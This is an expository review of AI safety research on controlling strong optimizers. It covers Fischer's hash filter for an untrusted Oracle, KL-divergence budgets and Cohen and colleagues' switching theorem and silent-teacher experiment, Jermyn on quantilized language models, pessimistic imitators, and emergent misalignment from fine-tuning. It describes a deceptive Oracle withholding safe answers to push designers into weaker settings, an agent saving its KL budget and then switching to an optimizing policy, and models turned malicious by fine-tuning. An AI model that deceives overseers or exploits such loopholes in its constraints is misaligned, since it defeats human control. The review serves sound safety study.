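The acceptance rule requires the designers to know how the planner distributes its proposals. Fischer (2024), in *How to safely use an optimizer*, tries to get a random adequate answer from an optimizer about which almost nothing is known. The optimizer, called the Oracle, is very good at finding outputs that score well but may secretly choose among them to serve its own goal.

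Let *A* be the number of adequate outputs and *D* the number of those that are dangerous. The designers randomly choose a hash function, which gives every possible output a number from 0 to *m* − 1 as if at random. They then accept only adequate outputs whose number is 0. Each adequate output passes with probability 1/*m*, so the chance that any dangerous one passes is at most *D*/*m*. About *A*/*m* adequate outputs should pass, and the chance that none does is at most *m*/*A*. If *m* is much larger than *D* and much smaller than *A*, the filter will probably remove every dangerous output and leave some safe ones. The designers can check the Oracle's answer by computing its score and its hash.

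For example, suppose there are a trillion adequate outputs, of which 10,000 are dangerous, and *m* is 100 million. The chance that at least one dangerous output survives is at most 1 in 10,000. About 10,000 adequate outputs should survive, and the chance that none does is also at most 1 in 10,000. The Oracle can choose any of the survivors, but probably none of them is dangerous.

This is a version of the *K* bound in which the trusted distribution is an even choice among all adequate outputs. The Oracle can return an output only if it passes the filter, so it can raise that output's probability by at most a factor of *A*/*m*, or 10,000. Since one in 100 million adequate outputs is dangerous, the chance of a dangerous output is again at most 1 in 10,000. If the designers raise *m* until only about one output survives on average, the Oracle has almost no choice left and the method approximates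 a quantilizer with a uniform base distribution, but more than a third of the time no output will survive. Fischer also suggests imitating other base distributions by giving their more likely outputs a better chance of passing the filter.

The construction uses a strong search to find an answer but leaves most of the choice to chance, so it works only if dangerous outputs are rare among adequate ones. One reader of *How to safely use an optimizer* objected that many dangers are common among them. In the reader's example, the Oracle produces a plan to cure cancer in which a database keeps its default password. Most adequate plans have the same flaw, because security takes extra work and doesn't help cure cancer. Outsiders find the database and copy the Oracle. Fischer replied that people can guard against ordinary security failures, for example by keeping the Oracle off the internet, and that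 removing a superintelligent adversary from the problem would still be extremely useful. Fischer agreed that nobody should use the method for goals that most adequate outputs would achieve by dangerous means.

The reader added that even a little freedom could help the Oracle exploit such a flaw. Suppose half the adequate plans use an insecure database, so a random plan is insecure half the time. If two plans survive the filter, the Oracle can return an insecure one three-quarters of the time, and if ten survive, about 99.9 per cent of the time. With 10,000 survivors, it almost certainly can. The filter in the earlier example is therefore very effective against one-in-100-million dangers but almost useless against a flaw that half the plans share.

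The extra constraint also makes the Oracle's task harder. If it can only generate adequate outputs and test them against the filter, it will need about *m* of them before one passes. Fischer hopes that knowing the hash function would let the Oracle search more efficiently.

Choosing *m* is harder still, because nobody knows *A* or *D*. Fischer thinks the gap between them is probably many orders of magnitude, and that designers could estimate *A* from easier problems with known solutions. If the Oracle returns nothing, the designers may be tempted to try again with a smaller *m*. A deceptive Oracle might withhold safe answers to get them to do so. In the earlier example, lowering *m* from 100 million to 1,000 would let about ten dangerous outputs through. The designers could compare several Oracles to catch this, but Fischer warns that sufficiently capable Oracles might all adopt the same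 strategy.

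## How a small divergence from a base model can bring out an optimizing agent

Designers who can't trust a planner might instead take their options from a base model, which is a language model trained only to predict text. Ordinary people wrote most text, so most of what the model writes should be fairly ordinary too. They could then train the model for reward while limiting its KL divergence from the base model. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) write in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that developers train all the most advanced language models this way. The method seems mild because a model that stays close to ordinary text appears to have little room for strong optimization.

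But an accurate predictor must continue texts by all kinds of authors, and some of them optimize hard. It may have to predict the next move in a game between chess programs, or the next message from a scheming AI in a novel. The base model can do this without having goals of its own, by simulating the author as an agent and reproducing its behaviour. If training for reward makes the model usually simulate a strongly optimizing agent, the whole system optimizes strongly.

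### The one-time cost of switching

Suppose the base model gives probability *p* to a strong optimizer writing the rest of a text. If the optimizer would write some continuation with probability π, the base model gives that continuation a probability of at least *p*π. A new model that always imitates the optimizer therefore has a density ratio to the base model of at most 1/*p* for every continuation, and a KL divergence from it of at most ln(1/*p*). If *p* is one in 1,000, this bound is about 6.9 nats, however long the text is.

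A small example shows when the agent pays this cost. Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Suppose there are only ten tokens, that an ordinary writer uses all of them equally often, and that an optimizer always writes the same one, A. The base model starts by giving the optimizer a probability of 0.001. An agent that writes A every time then pays the following amounts, where the cost of each A is the logarithm of one over the base model's probability for it:

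| Token | Cost in nats | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| First A | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| Second A | 2.22 | 4.51 |
| Third A | 1.70 | 6.22 |
| Fourth A | 0.60 | 6.81 |
| Fifth A | 0.09 | 6.90 |
| All later As together | 0.01 | 6.91 |

After three As, the base model gives the two authors about equal probability, and after five it gives the optimizer 99 per cent. From then on, the base model predicts A, so writing A adds almost nothing to the divergence. If the base model had given probability only to the ordinary writer, every A would have added 2.30 nats, and a thousand of them about 2,300.

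Designers who look at the average per token could easily miss the switch. Over a thousand tokens it comes to 0.007 nats each.

### Jermyn on quantilizing a language model

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* (Jermyn, 2022) considers a quantilizer whose base distribution is a language model. The designers tell the model in a prompt that it is a good person who wants to accomplish some task, and that the person's plan follows. The model writes 1/*q* plans and the system keeps the best. If the model writes only one, the system is about as capable as a random good person, so it is very unlikely to take over the world or to solve problems in quantum chemistry. Even then, the plan might come from someone who only thinks he is good, because such a person also fits the prompt.

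The designers could ask for an extremely capable person. The model might then write as a biologist whose beneficial technology happens to make engineered pandemics easier, but Jermyn regards this as a risk of making anyone more capable. He worries more about the system sampling many plans. The best plan might come from a biologist more capable than any now alive, or from an extremely capable present-day biologist having the best insight of his life. It might also come from a deceptive AI pretending to be a good human biologist.

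This last case is more likely when the task is harder for humans. Suppose the base model gives a one-in-a-million probability that the author is such an AI, and the AI would solve the problem half the time. If human biologists would solve it 1 per cent of the time, the AI wrote about one in 20,000 solutions. If they would solve it only once in ten million attempts, the AI wrote about five in six. The base model's probability of a deceptive AI is the same in both cases, but selecting for a solution that humans almost never find makes an AI author much more likely.

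Jermyn concludes that quantilizing a language model increases its danger about as much as its power. He also thinks the method is a poor use of computation, because each additional bit of selection doubles the number of plans the model must write. Developers would probably gain more by training a larger model for longer.

One commenter replied that quantilizers were supposed to be safer than systems that optimize without an underlying model, in cases where the training distribution is safe and light filtering is enough. They were never supposed to be safer than the underlying model itself. The commenter expected the trade-off between filtering and safety to matter less than the dangers already present in the training distribution. Both matter in the biology example, since the AI author comes from the base model but would hardly ever appear without the filtering. The commenter also suggested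 saving computation by training a second model on the filtered plans.

Taylor's quantilizer theorem requires only that the average hidden cost of an action under the base distribution be finite and small. Another commenter objected that the guarantee disappears if the cost of an action has no upper limit. The theorem doesn't require a limit, but the objection is a good one in practice because designers can't measure the average when costs are unlimited. For example, an action with a probability of one in a billion and a cost of a billion adds 1 to the average, but a million sample plans would almost certainly not include it.

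A third commenter proposed reaching high performance gradually through online generative modelling. The model's own outputs go back into its training data, so what counts as a fairly good result for the model drifts upwards. Designers could keep asking only for the work of a fairly good biologist. Jermyn thought this might avoid a sudden jump from humanlike authors to AI ones, but didn't find it very comforting, because a continuous path could also lead from an average human to a dangerous AI. The selection also compounds from round to round, as it does in the cross-entropy method.

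### A theorem about unprecedented events

The biology example uses an invented probability for the deceptive AI. Cohen and colleagues prove a lower bound on a probability of this kind for an idealized base model. The model learns to imitate a trusted demonstrator by Solomonoff induction, an ideal prediction method that no computer can carry out exactly. It treats every possible program as a hypothesis about how the demonstrator acts. A program of *n* bits starts with a weight of 2^−*n*, and Bayes' rule then raises the weights of programs that predict well. An agent maximizes a utility function *U* while keeping its KL divergence from this model within a budget.

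The theorem concerns the moment when an unprecedented event *E* happens, meaning any event that has not occurred before in the agent's history. The proof has five steps.

1. Take any program that might describe the demonstrator. Write a second program that behaves identically until *E* happens, and then searches for a policy whose expected utility exceeds some target and follows that policy.
2. The second program is longer because it must also describe *U*, *E* and the target, and because the switch and the search routine take a fixed number of bits. Let Δ be the total number of extra bits. The second program then starts with at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the first.
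3. Until *E* happens, the two programs make identical predictions. Every observation therefore changes both weights by the same factor, and their ratio stays the same.
4. The same construction works for every program. When *E* happens, the switching programs together have at least 2^−Δ of the total weight.
5. The base model's probability for any sequence of actions is therefore at least 2^−Δ times the searching policy's probability for it, so the KL divergence of the searching policy is at most Δ ln 2 nats.

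This is the one-time switching cost with *p* = 2^−Δ. The target can be any value below the highest achievable one, so a nearly optimal policy exists within a budget of Δ ln 2. An agent that maximizes *U* within that budget will score at least as high as that policy, so it will behave badly if only bad behaviour can score that highly.

In the version posted in 2024, Cohen and colleagues give the limit as Δ/log 2, but step 5 gives Δ log 2. With natural logarithms, these are 1.44Δ and 0.69Δ, so the printed limit is about twice as large as it needs to be. The theorem is still true, because a policy within the smaller limit is also within the larger one. The two limits would be equal with base-two logarithms, but the paper's experiments measure KL divergence in nats.

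Step 3 explains why more data about the demonstrator barely helps. Nothing the demonstrator does before *E* can distinguish a program that will switch from one that won't. One part of Δ depends on the length of the history, because the proof multiplies the target by the probability of everything observed so far, which may be tiny. But describing the size of a tiny number takes few bits. A number near 2^−1,000,000 needs only a few dozen, if an error of a factor of two is acceptable.

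Cohen and colleagues show that there are still simple unprecedented events to come, however long the history. The arrival of any particular moment is unprecedented, and some distant moments have very short descriptions, such as "step 10 to the power of 100". They prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity. An agent with no urgent task could therefore imitate the base model until such an event, which uses none of its divergence budget, and then use the whole budget on switching.

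The theorem matters less for a small fixed budget than for one that grows with time. Ten nats would allow a switch only if Δ were about 14 bits or less, and a utility function, an event and a search routine will hardly ever fit into 14 bits. But suppose Δ is 10,000 bits and designers allow 0.01 nats per token. After imitating the base model for about 700,000 tokens, an agent will have enough unused budget to switch.

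### An experiment with a teacher and a student

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same kind of switch in a real language model, Mixtral. They trained an agent to write the teacher's lines in a conversation, while Mixtral wrote the student's. A second model rated how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the rating was the teacher's reward. Mixtral was also the base model, and the agent had a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole 256-token conversation.

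The more common method subtracts a fixed penalty for KL divergence at each token, but the researchers couldn't make it work. Once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the reward outweighed the penalty, and when they raised the penalty enough to prevent this, the agent never learned much. So they built a network that could not exceed its KL budget, which they raised gradually during training.

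An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages, and the student's replies were empty too. The teacher used much of its budget in the first few turns, after which staying silent added little divergence. It also switched from double to single spacing, which again used budget roughly only once and left room for more replies, and so for more reward. With 10 nats, the teacher had too little budget to change the spacing or guarantee empty replies, but it still used almost all of it to move towards silence, with moderate success.

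GPT-3.5-turbo, another language model, then compared pairs of conversations. It usually preferred the one with less optimization:

| Comparison | More optimized teacher judged better | More optimized teacher judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against base model | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10 nats against base model | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

The researchers then doubled the length of the conversations and kept the total budget the same, which halved the average divergence per token. The teacher gave empty responses about as often as before with a budget of 10 nats and more often with 20. If the average determined its behavior, the teacher should have become more normal. The researchers recommend that developers consider the total KL divergence instead of the average per token.

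A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a probability of about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would repeatedly say nothing to a student who has just said "I didn't want to bother you." They infer that the agent diverged more from the people whose conversations Mixtral learned from than from Mixtral. This is plausible, though Mixtral's training text may also have included transcripts with missing lines. In that case, the base model may have predicted its training text correctly, but the text was a poor guide to how teachers behave.

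The experiment supports only part of the theory. In the theorem, nearly optimal behaviour requires little divergence from the base model *because* it is optimal, since a short program can find it by search. Silence is simple for a different reason. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test the link from optimality to simplicity, and that present systems are too weak to show the failure exactly as theorized. A silent teacher is also not a simulated optimizer. Experiments on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task changes a model's behaviour much more widely, are more direct evidence about simulated characters.

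The evidence is also fairly narrow. The researchers used one task and ran three agents with 20 nats and four with 10, then discarded one of the four because it had learned to get much less reward than the others. But the experiment does show in a real model that a small initial divergence from the base model can produce a lasting change in an agent's behaviour.

### KL budgets compared with density-ratio limits

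A quantilizer limits the density ratio to 1/*q* for each action separately, whereas a KL budget limits only an average. The difference is greatest for rare events. The next table compares how far each limit lets an agent raise the probability of a one-in-a-million disaster. It matches a budget of *D* nats with a quantilizer that has 1/*q* = e^*D*.

| Limit | Highest probability under a KL budget | Highest probability under a density-ratio limit |
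|---|---|---|
| 1 nat | 0.095 | 0.000003 |
| 5 nats | 0.41 | 0.00015 |
| 10 nats | 0.76 | 0.022 |
| 14 nats | 1 | 1 |

To reach a probability of 0.76, the agent makes the disaster about 760,000 times as likely, and the logarithm of that ratio is 13.5. The KL divergence weights this logarithm by only 0.76. All other outcomes become less likely, which lowers the average slightly further, to 10 nats.

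Making disasters much rarer in the base model gives little extra protection under a KL budget. If the disaster's base probability drops from one in a million to one in a trillion, a budget of 10 nats still allows a probability of 0.39, about half of what it allowed before. Under the density-ratio limit, the allowed probability falls by a factor of a million, to 0.00000002. Both figures assume that the agent makes the disaster as likely as the limit allows, which it has reason to do if the disaster also gets the highest score.

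Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, analyse the method that maximises the reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base model. Without the penalty, the best policy writes only the texts with the highest reward, which they consider a defect even when the reward is accurate. With the penalty, the best policy has the same exponential form as the planner that starts from plausible plans and shifts towards those with higher scores, where the score is the reward divided by β. They interpret this as Bayesian updating, with the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

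A penalty can therefore also limit the density ratio. If the reward for a whole text lies between 0 and 1, the best policy makes no text more than e^(1/β) times as likely as it is under the base model. But the result is very sensitive to β. If a one-in-a-million text has a reward of 1 and all others have 0, its probability under the best policy is 0.02 when β is 0.1, 0.75 when β is 0.067, and 0.998 when β is 0.05. The limit also becomes very loose if rewards accumulate. With 50 replies worth up to 1 each and β at 0.1, the ratio can reach e^500. This fits the problem Cohen and colleagues had with a fixed penalty, since the agent's total reward kept growing after it had incurred the penalty for the switch.

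They also considered limiting the total variation distance, which is the amount of probability a policy moves from some courses of action to others. They proved that under this limit, the only actions that become more likely are those optimal for the flawed utility function. A limit of 0.1, for example, lets the agent give a probability of 0.1 to something the base model would never do. A KL budget at least forbids this, because the KL divergence is infinite if the agent gives any probability to an action to which the base model gives zero probability.

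### Whether real models leave this loophole

Cohen and colleagues say the main limitation of their negative results is that the theorem's base model considers every possible program, which no real model does. But they argue that Solomonoff induction formalizes extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so a failure there is a reason to be wary as real systems become more careful and open-minded.

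This reply is reasonable but leaves a gap, because a trained network might never give the switching programs as much weight as the theorem requires. The simpler argument about switching requires only that the base model give some probability to the optimizer's text and then predict that text well given its beginning. A model trained on a wide range of text will probably meet the first condition. The second is harder to meet, because a model can do only a limited amount of computation for each token and so can't reproduce the results of a search that takes far more.

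Suppose a chess agent plays the moves that a very strong program would choose, and the base model, a weaker player, gives each of those moves a probability of 0.3. Each move then adds 1.2 nats of KL divergence, even after the base model has started predicting a strong program's moves. Forty moves add 48 nats, more than twice the larger budget in the teacher experiment. The divergence therefore keeps growing after the initial switch to strong play, and a total KL budget limits how many strong moves the agent can make.

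But a plan may need few surprising choices. A divergence of ten nats is enough to pick one option out of 22,000 equally likely ones with certainty, and the rest of the plan can be ordinary. The agent's own training for reward can supply the search that identifies this option, so the base model doesn't have to reproduce that search. A model that writes out its reasoning can also spread a long search over thousands of tokens, each easy to predict from the ones before. Some bad strategies, such as the silent teacher's, need no search beyond the base model's ability.

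The ceiling also rises as base models improve. If the base model in the chess example gave each strong move a probability of 0.9, forty such moves would use only 4.2 nats of the KL budget. The better the base model predicts strong moves, the less a KL budget restrains an agent that plays them. So the objection from limited computation is a good reason to doubt that the theorem describes present systems, but a weaker reason to expect that the problem won't arise in future ones.

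The forum discussion *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* makes a more optimistic argument. In its example, a man asks a wish-granting device to get his mother out of a burning building, and the device blows up the building, which throws her out. The post suggests that failures of this kind were common in the game-playing systems of the 2010s and are uncommon in language models. One possible reason is that newer training methods measure how much an update changes the probabilities of actions, and keep that change small. If a model has learned to carry people out through the front door, it is unlikely to use explosives unless something similar has succeeded before.

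But many of these methods limit the distance from the *previous* version of the policy, and small steps can add up. If the policy were a normal distribution whose mean moved in the same direction every time, 1,000 updates of 0.0001 nats each would leave it 100 nats from where it began. The post notes that some methods penalize distance from a fixed reference model. It also acknowledges that designers want small changes in *outcomes*, whereas these methods limit changes in actions.

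A reply in the same discussion suggested that the KL term mostly works at the level of sentences, keeping the model from writing gibberish but doing little to restrain its long-term plans. The model might write long, beautiful paragraphs that lead naturally to the conclusion that it should cheat. This agrees with the switching argument, because once a text has begun to argue for cheating, the argument is likely to continue even under the base model.

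In a LessWrong thread about the paper, also titled *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one reader compared the silent teacher to adversarial examples in image recognition. An attacker makes a small change to a picture, and the classifier gives a completely different answer. The changed picture stays close to the original, much as a KL budget keeps the agent close to the base model. Checking images at several scales helps against such attacks, so the reader proposed checking text both token by token and as a summary. A summary such as "the teacher never speaks" would look strange even though each blank line is easy to predict. The reader added that someone would have to test whether strange behaviour produces improbable summaries.

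### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose changing the base model instead of the budget. An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages over its hypotheses about the demonstrator, so an action that only one far-fetched hypothesis predicts still gets some probability, which the agent can exploit. They propose using a pessimistic imitator instead, which Cohen and other researchers had developed earlier. It gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator what to do.

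A hypothesis counts as plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the more likely ones. Suppose there are three hypotheses about an office worker, with weights of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01:

| | Send an email | Wait | Delete the records | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hypothesis (0.60) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | – |
| Second hypothesis (0.39) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | – |
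| Third hypothesis (0.01) | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |
| Ordinary Bayesian imitator | 0.612 | 0.378 | 0.01 | – |
| Pessimistic imitator, α = 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Pessimistic imitator, α = 0.005 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

An agent with a KL budget of 4.6 nats relative to the ordinary imitator could delete the records every time. No finite budget relative to either pessimistic imitator would let the agent delete them, because these imitators give an action zero probability if even one plausible hypothesis rules it out.

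If the true demonstrator is among the plausible hypotheses, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does. The agent's KL divergence from the imitator is therefore at least as large as its divergence from the demonstrator, so a limit on the first is at least as strict as the same limit on the second. This guarantees that the agent won't do anything the demonstrator would never do. The paper describes this as replacing the principle "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

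The last row of the table shows the drawback of this protection. With a lower α, the imitator takes the third hypothesis seriously and can only ask. Yet designers need a low α to be confident that the true demonstrator is on the list. To keep the chance that the demonstrator ever drops off the list below δ, α must be less than δ times the weight the demonstrator had before any data. If it takes 1,000 bits to describe the demonstrator, that weight is 2^−1000, and the imitator must take a great many strange hypotheses seriously until the data rule them out.

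Requests for help become rarer over time, but they may never stop. The earlier research proved that the cubes of the probabilities of asking at each step have a finite sum, so the probability must approach zero. If the probability at step t were 1/t^0.4, for example, the sum would be finite, but the imitator would ask about 6,600 times in the first million steps and would always eventually ask again. The proof also concerns an agent that only imitates. An agent that pursues reward may keep entering unfamiliar situations, where plausible hypotheses disagree most.

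Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation to this imitator, so Cohen and colleagues could not test it. Developers could train several models and take the lowest probability that any of them gives to an action. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where catastrophes are possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover all the relevant hypotheses. Taking the lowest probability won't reveal an error that all the models share.

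The remedy would also limit what the agent can achieve. The authors expect it to allow performance somewhat above the human level without catastrophe, but not the best possible. One reader in the LessWrong thread objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what people can't. Another replied that if designers can extrapolate from past rewards to a new situation, they can probably extrapolate from past behaviour too, though normal behaviour is not necessarily safe. The first reader thought that rewards extrapolate further, because a person can judge that a chess game has been won or that malaria has been cured even if no person would have taken some of the steps. This seems right, and it means that the remedy excludes surprising good plans as well as surprising bad ones. The same reader wondered what the imitator would ask in such cases, since a person who has no idea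 how to cure malaria can't tell it which experiment to run next.

Two related proposals apply similar caution elsewhere. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, use it to judge an agent's actions by searching for hypotheses that are both cautious and plausible. They leave open how to turn their results into practical guardrails. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, have the agent believe that a reward of −*L* is possible, where *L* is large, although its real rewards lie between 0 and 1. Once it has received high rewards consistently, it becomes reluctant to try new schemes that might plausibly go wrong. If a familiar plan earns 0.9 and a new one would earn 1 if nothing went wrong, an agent with *L* = 1,000 will refuse the new plan whenever it sees more than about a one-in-10,000 chance of the large loss.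 It will also refuse harmless new plans if it can't rule out the loss with that much confidence.

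## What fine-tuning experiments show about small changes and simulated characters

The switching-cost argument implies that a model can stay close to its base model and still write as a very different character. Some evidence about this comes from fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a small set of examples. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on conversations in which the assistant answered coding requests with insecure code. The resulting model also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment.

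A change made by fine-tuning can be small in three senses. It may use few training examples, alter few of the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or leave the new model with a low KL divergence from the original, so that the two give similar probabilities to the texts the new one writes. A KL budget limits only the divergence, and the numbers of examples and altered parameters don't reliably predict it. Suppose that changing a single parameter makes a model write a certain token with probability 0.99 instead of 0.1 at every step. Each token then adds about 2.2 nats of divergence, so a 100-token reply adds over 220. Conversely, training might alter every parameter slightly and leave the text almost the same.

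These experiments also usually start from a finished assistant. Even if the new model had a low KL divergence from that assistant, we could not infer how far it is from the base model.

### Few training examples

Betley's team used 6,000 coding requests. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a coding model with public parameters. It did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code with an educational framing. The educational control is informative because the model still learned to write insecure code, but without an apparent bad motive.

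Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI got the same effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) by training models on 6,000 examples of bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. They tested the models on 44 prompts, including a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Training on correct advice did not have this effect.

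Mild misalignment appeared even when some of the 6,000 examples were harmless. With health advice, a quarter of the answers being wrong was enough, but with code it took three-quarters. Further fine-tuning could quickly reverse the change. Training an insecure-code model on secure code for 35 steps, with four examples per step, reduced its share of misaligned answers to 0.1 per cent. The same number of steps on correct health advice reduced it to 0.5 per cent.

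Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment through reinforcement learning, by rewarding the model for wrong answers without giving it examples to copy. They infer that general misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it. In the main text, they measure the change by examples and internal activity, and give no KL divergence.

### Few changed parameters

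Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues looked for the simplest setting in which the effect occurs. Wang and colleagues report that this team worked with models as small as half a billion parameters, and found that a 14-billion-parameter model could give misaligned answers 40 per cent of the time while remaining coherent 99 per cent of the time. The smallest change they tried was a rank-one adapter on a single weight matrix. A matrix with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns contains 25 million numbers, but a rank-one change to it is the product of one column and one row, so training sets only 10,000 numbers. The altered layer responds to one pattern in its input by adding one pattern to its output.

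An adapter with few parameters can still have a large effect if its scaling factor is high, because that factor magnifies whatever the adapter adds. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), which questions how robust emergent misalignment is, used a scaling factor of 256 for a rank-one adapter, compared with 64 for a rank-32 adapter.

A later study by Soligo's team measured the overall size of the parameter changes instead of their number. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the study found a model needs a smaller change to become misaligned in general than to become misaligned only on the narrow task. This would explain why a model trained on bad medical advice also becomes misaligned in other areas. But the size of a parameter change is not KL divergence either, and a small change in a sensitive direction may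 affect the text more than a large change in another direction.

### Features that represent characters

These results show that behaviour changed broadly, but they do not show that the model switched to another character. To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable kind of text. They looked for features that became more active after the fine-tuning, then added or subtracted each one to see how the answers changed.

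From 2.1 million features, the researchers picked out ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest, named the "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers in the style of a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. Several of the other features relate to sarcasm. The toxic persona feature also became more active when only 5 per cent of the training data was bad, a level at which the tests found no misaligned answers.

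Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Adding a single feature could make an aligned model give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time. They searched a million web documents for the source of these features and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency.

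The loss of safety training can't fully explain why fine-tuning on bad advice makes models misaligned, although it may contribute in models that have had such training. Wang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and the same fine-tuning made it about as misaligned as the ordinary version.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), from the AI company Anthropic, proposes a more general account. On this account, a language model learns from its training text to simulate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Each further training example is then evidence about what the Assistant is like. Suppose the model gives a malicious Assistant a probability of one in a million, and a malicious Assistant is ten times as likely as a competent one to write a given piece of insecure code.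 After six such pieces the two are about equally likely, and after nine the malicious one is about a thousand times as likely. If the user had asked for insecure code, both would write it, so the examples would not be evidence of malice.

If fine-tuning worked exactly like this, it would also produce only a small KL divergence. A model that always wrote as the malicious Assistant would be at most ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats, from the original over a whole conversation. But Marks and colleagues think it is somewhat too strong to claim that fine-tuning is purely updating on evidence. Results are also mixed for inoculation prompting, which supplies an innocent explanation for the bad examples during training. Kaczér and colleagues told the model during training that it was "an evil, malicious assistant", so that the prompt would account for its behaviour. This reduced emergent misalignment by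 only a third to a half in a model with 7 billion parameters, though it worked better in one with 32 billion.

### How completely the character changes

The fine-tuned models still give acceptable answers to most questions, and some questions get bad answers more often than others. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, could use the model's internal activity before fine-tuning to predict which questions would get bad answers afterward. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue from a similar result that the model has not adopted a general evil persona.

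Researchers fine-tuned several models and asked each one 822 questions. For each question, they measured how far the original model's internal activity was from its average activity on the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuned models' answers tended to be less evil when this distance was greater, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and training data. This figure probably overstates how well the distance predicts a single answer, because it uses averages over groups of questions and the network layer with the best result.

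For comparison, Li and colleagues instructed four original models to act evil. These models' answers were more evil on average than those of the fine-tuned models, but their average correlation with distance was only −0.08, against −0.75 after fine-tuning. This contrast doesn't hold for every model, since the correlation was −0.66 in one instructed model and +0.69 in another.

One experiment is harder to reconcile with the idea that the model contains a single villainous character. Li and colleagues extracted the pattern of activity that distinguished misaligned answers in a model trained on insecure code. They then removed this pattern from a copy of the same original model trained on bad medical advice. If both models had adopted the same character, the medical model's misalignment should have fallen. Instead, it rose from 4.5 to 15.3 per cent, while removing the medical model's own pattern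 reduced it to 1.3 per cent.

These findings are evidence against the idea that fine-tuning switches the model completely to one character that then answers everything. They are consistent with a weaker version, in which fine-tuning makes several bad characters more likely and the prompt affects which one appears. A model that simulates authors would behave like this anyway, because a question about medicine and a question about code suggest different authors. But the weaker version predicts less, because almost any pattern of answers would fit it if the probability of each character can vary freely with every prompt.

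### What the results imply about KL divergence

The published rates of misalignment set a lower limit on the KL divergence. If a kind of reply had probability *u* under the original model and has probability *v* under the new one, the divergence per reply is at least

*v* ln(*v*/*u*) + (1 − *v*) ln((1 − *v*)/(1 − *u*))

In the experiments by Kaczér and colleagues, the original 7-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers to general questions 0.08 per cent of the time. Training on bad legal advice raised this to 25.3 per cent, which implies an average KL divergence of at least 1.2 nats per reply. Training on insecure code had a much weaker effect in this model, and the minimum there is only 0.12 nats. The true divergence could be many times larger, because it also includes every change in wording. The rates are consistent with a small KL divergence, but they don't show that it was small.

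Kaczér and colleagues also fine-tuned with a penalty on KL divergence from the original model. They wanted to prevent broad misalignment while still letting the model learn the narrow behaviour. Each percentage comes from a single training run:

| Training data | Broad misalignment, no penalty | Broad misalignment, KL penalty | Narrow misalignment, no penalty | Narrow misalignment, KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
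| Insecure code | 4.0% | 0.4% | 51.6% | 25.7% |
| Legal advice | 25.3% | 2.2% | 22.7% | 8.7% |
| Medical advice | 19.8% | 1.6% | 51.7% | 35.8% |
| Security advice | 26.3% | 2.0% | 16.8% | 6.6% |

The penalty removed over 90 per cent of the broad misalignment, but also 31 to 62 per cent of the narrow kind. One reason may be that the researchers computed it on the fine-tuning data, where the new behaviour has to differ from the old. Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues instead applied a KL penalty to separate examples of aligned behaviour. This did better than more sophisticated methods, but there was still a consistent trade-off between capability and alignment. The protection may also be fragile. Kaczér and colleagues cite a finding by Soligo's team that a little further training without the penalty brings the broad misalignment back.

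The fine-tuning experiments tested a KL penalty where it should be most effective, because every training example is a separate short conversation and the model has to switch characters again in each one. The penalty's success is therefore consistent with the argument that switching characters adds little KL divergence, which assumes one switch per text. If a switch adds 7 nats, a thousand one-reply conversations add up to 7,000 nats, while a single conversation with a thousand replies might still add only about 7. The main text reports the strength of the penalty but not the divergence that remained, so one can't compare the result with the 10 and 20 nats in the experiment by Cohen and colleagues.

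### A change of character and a rise in planning ability

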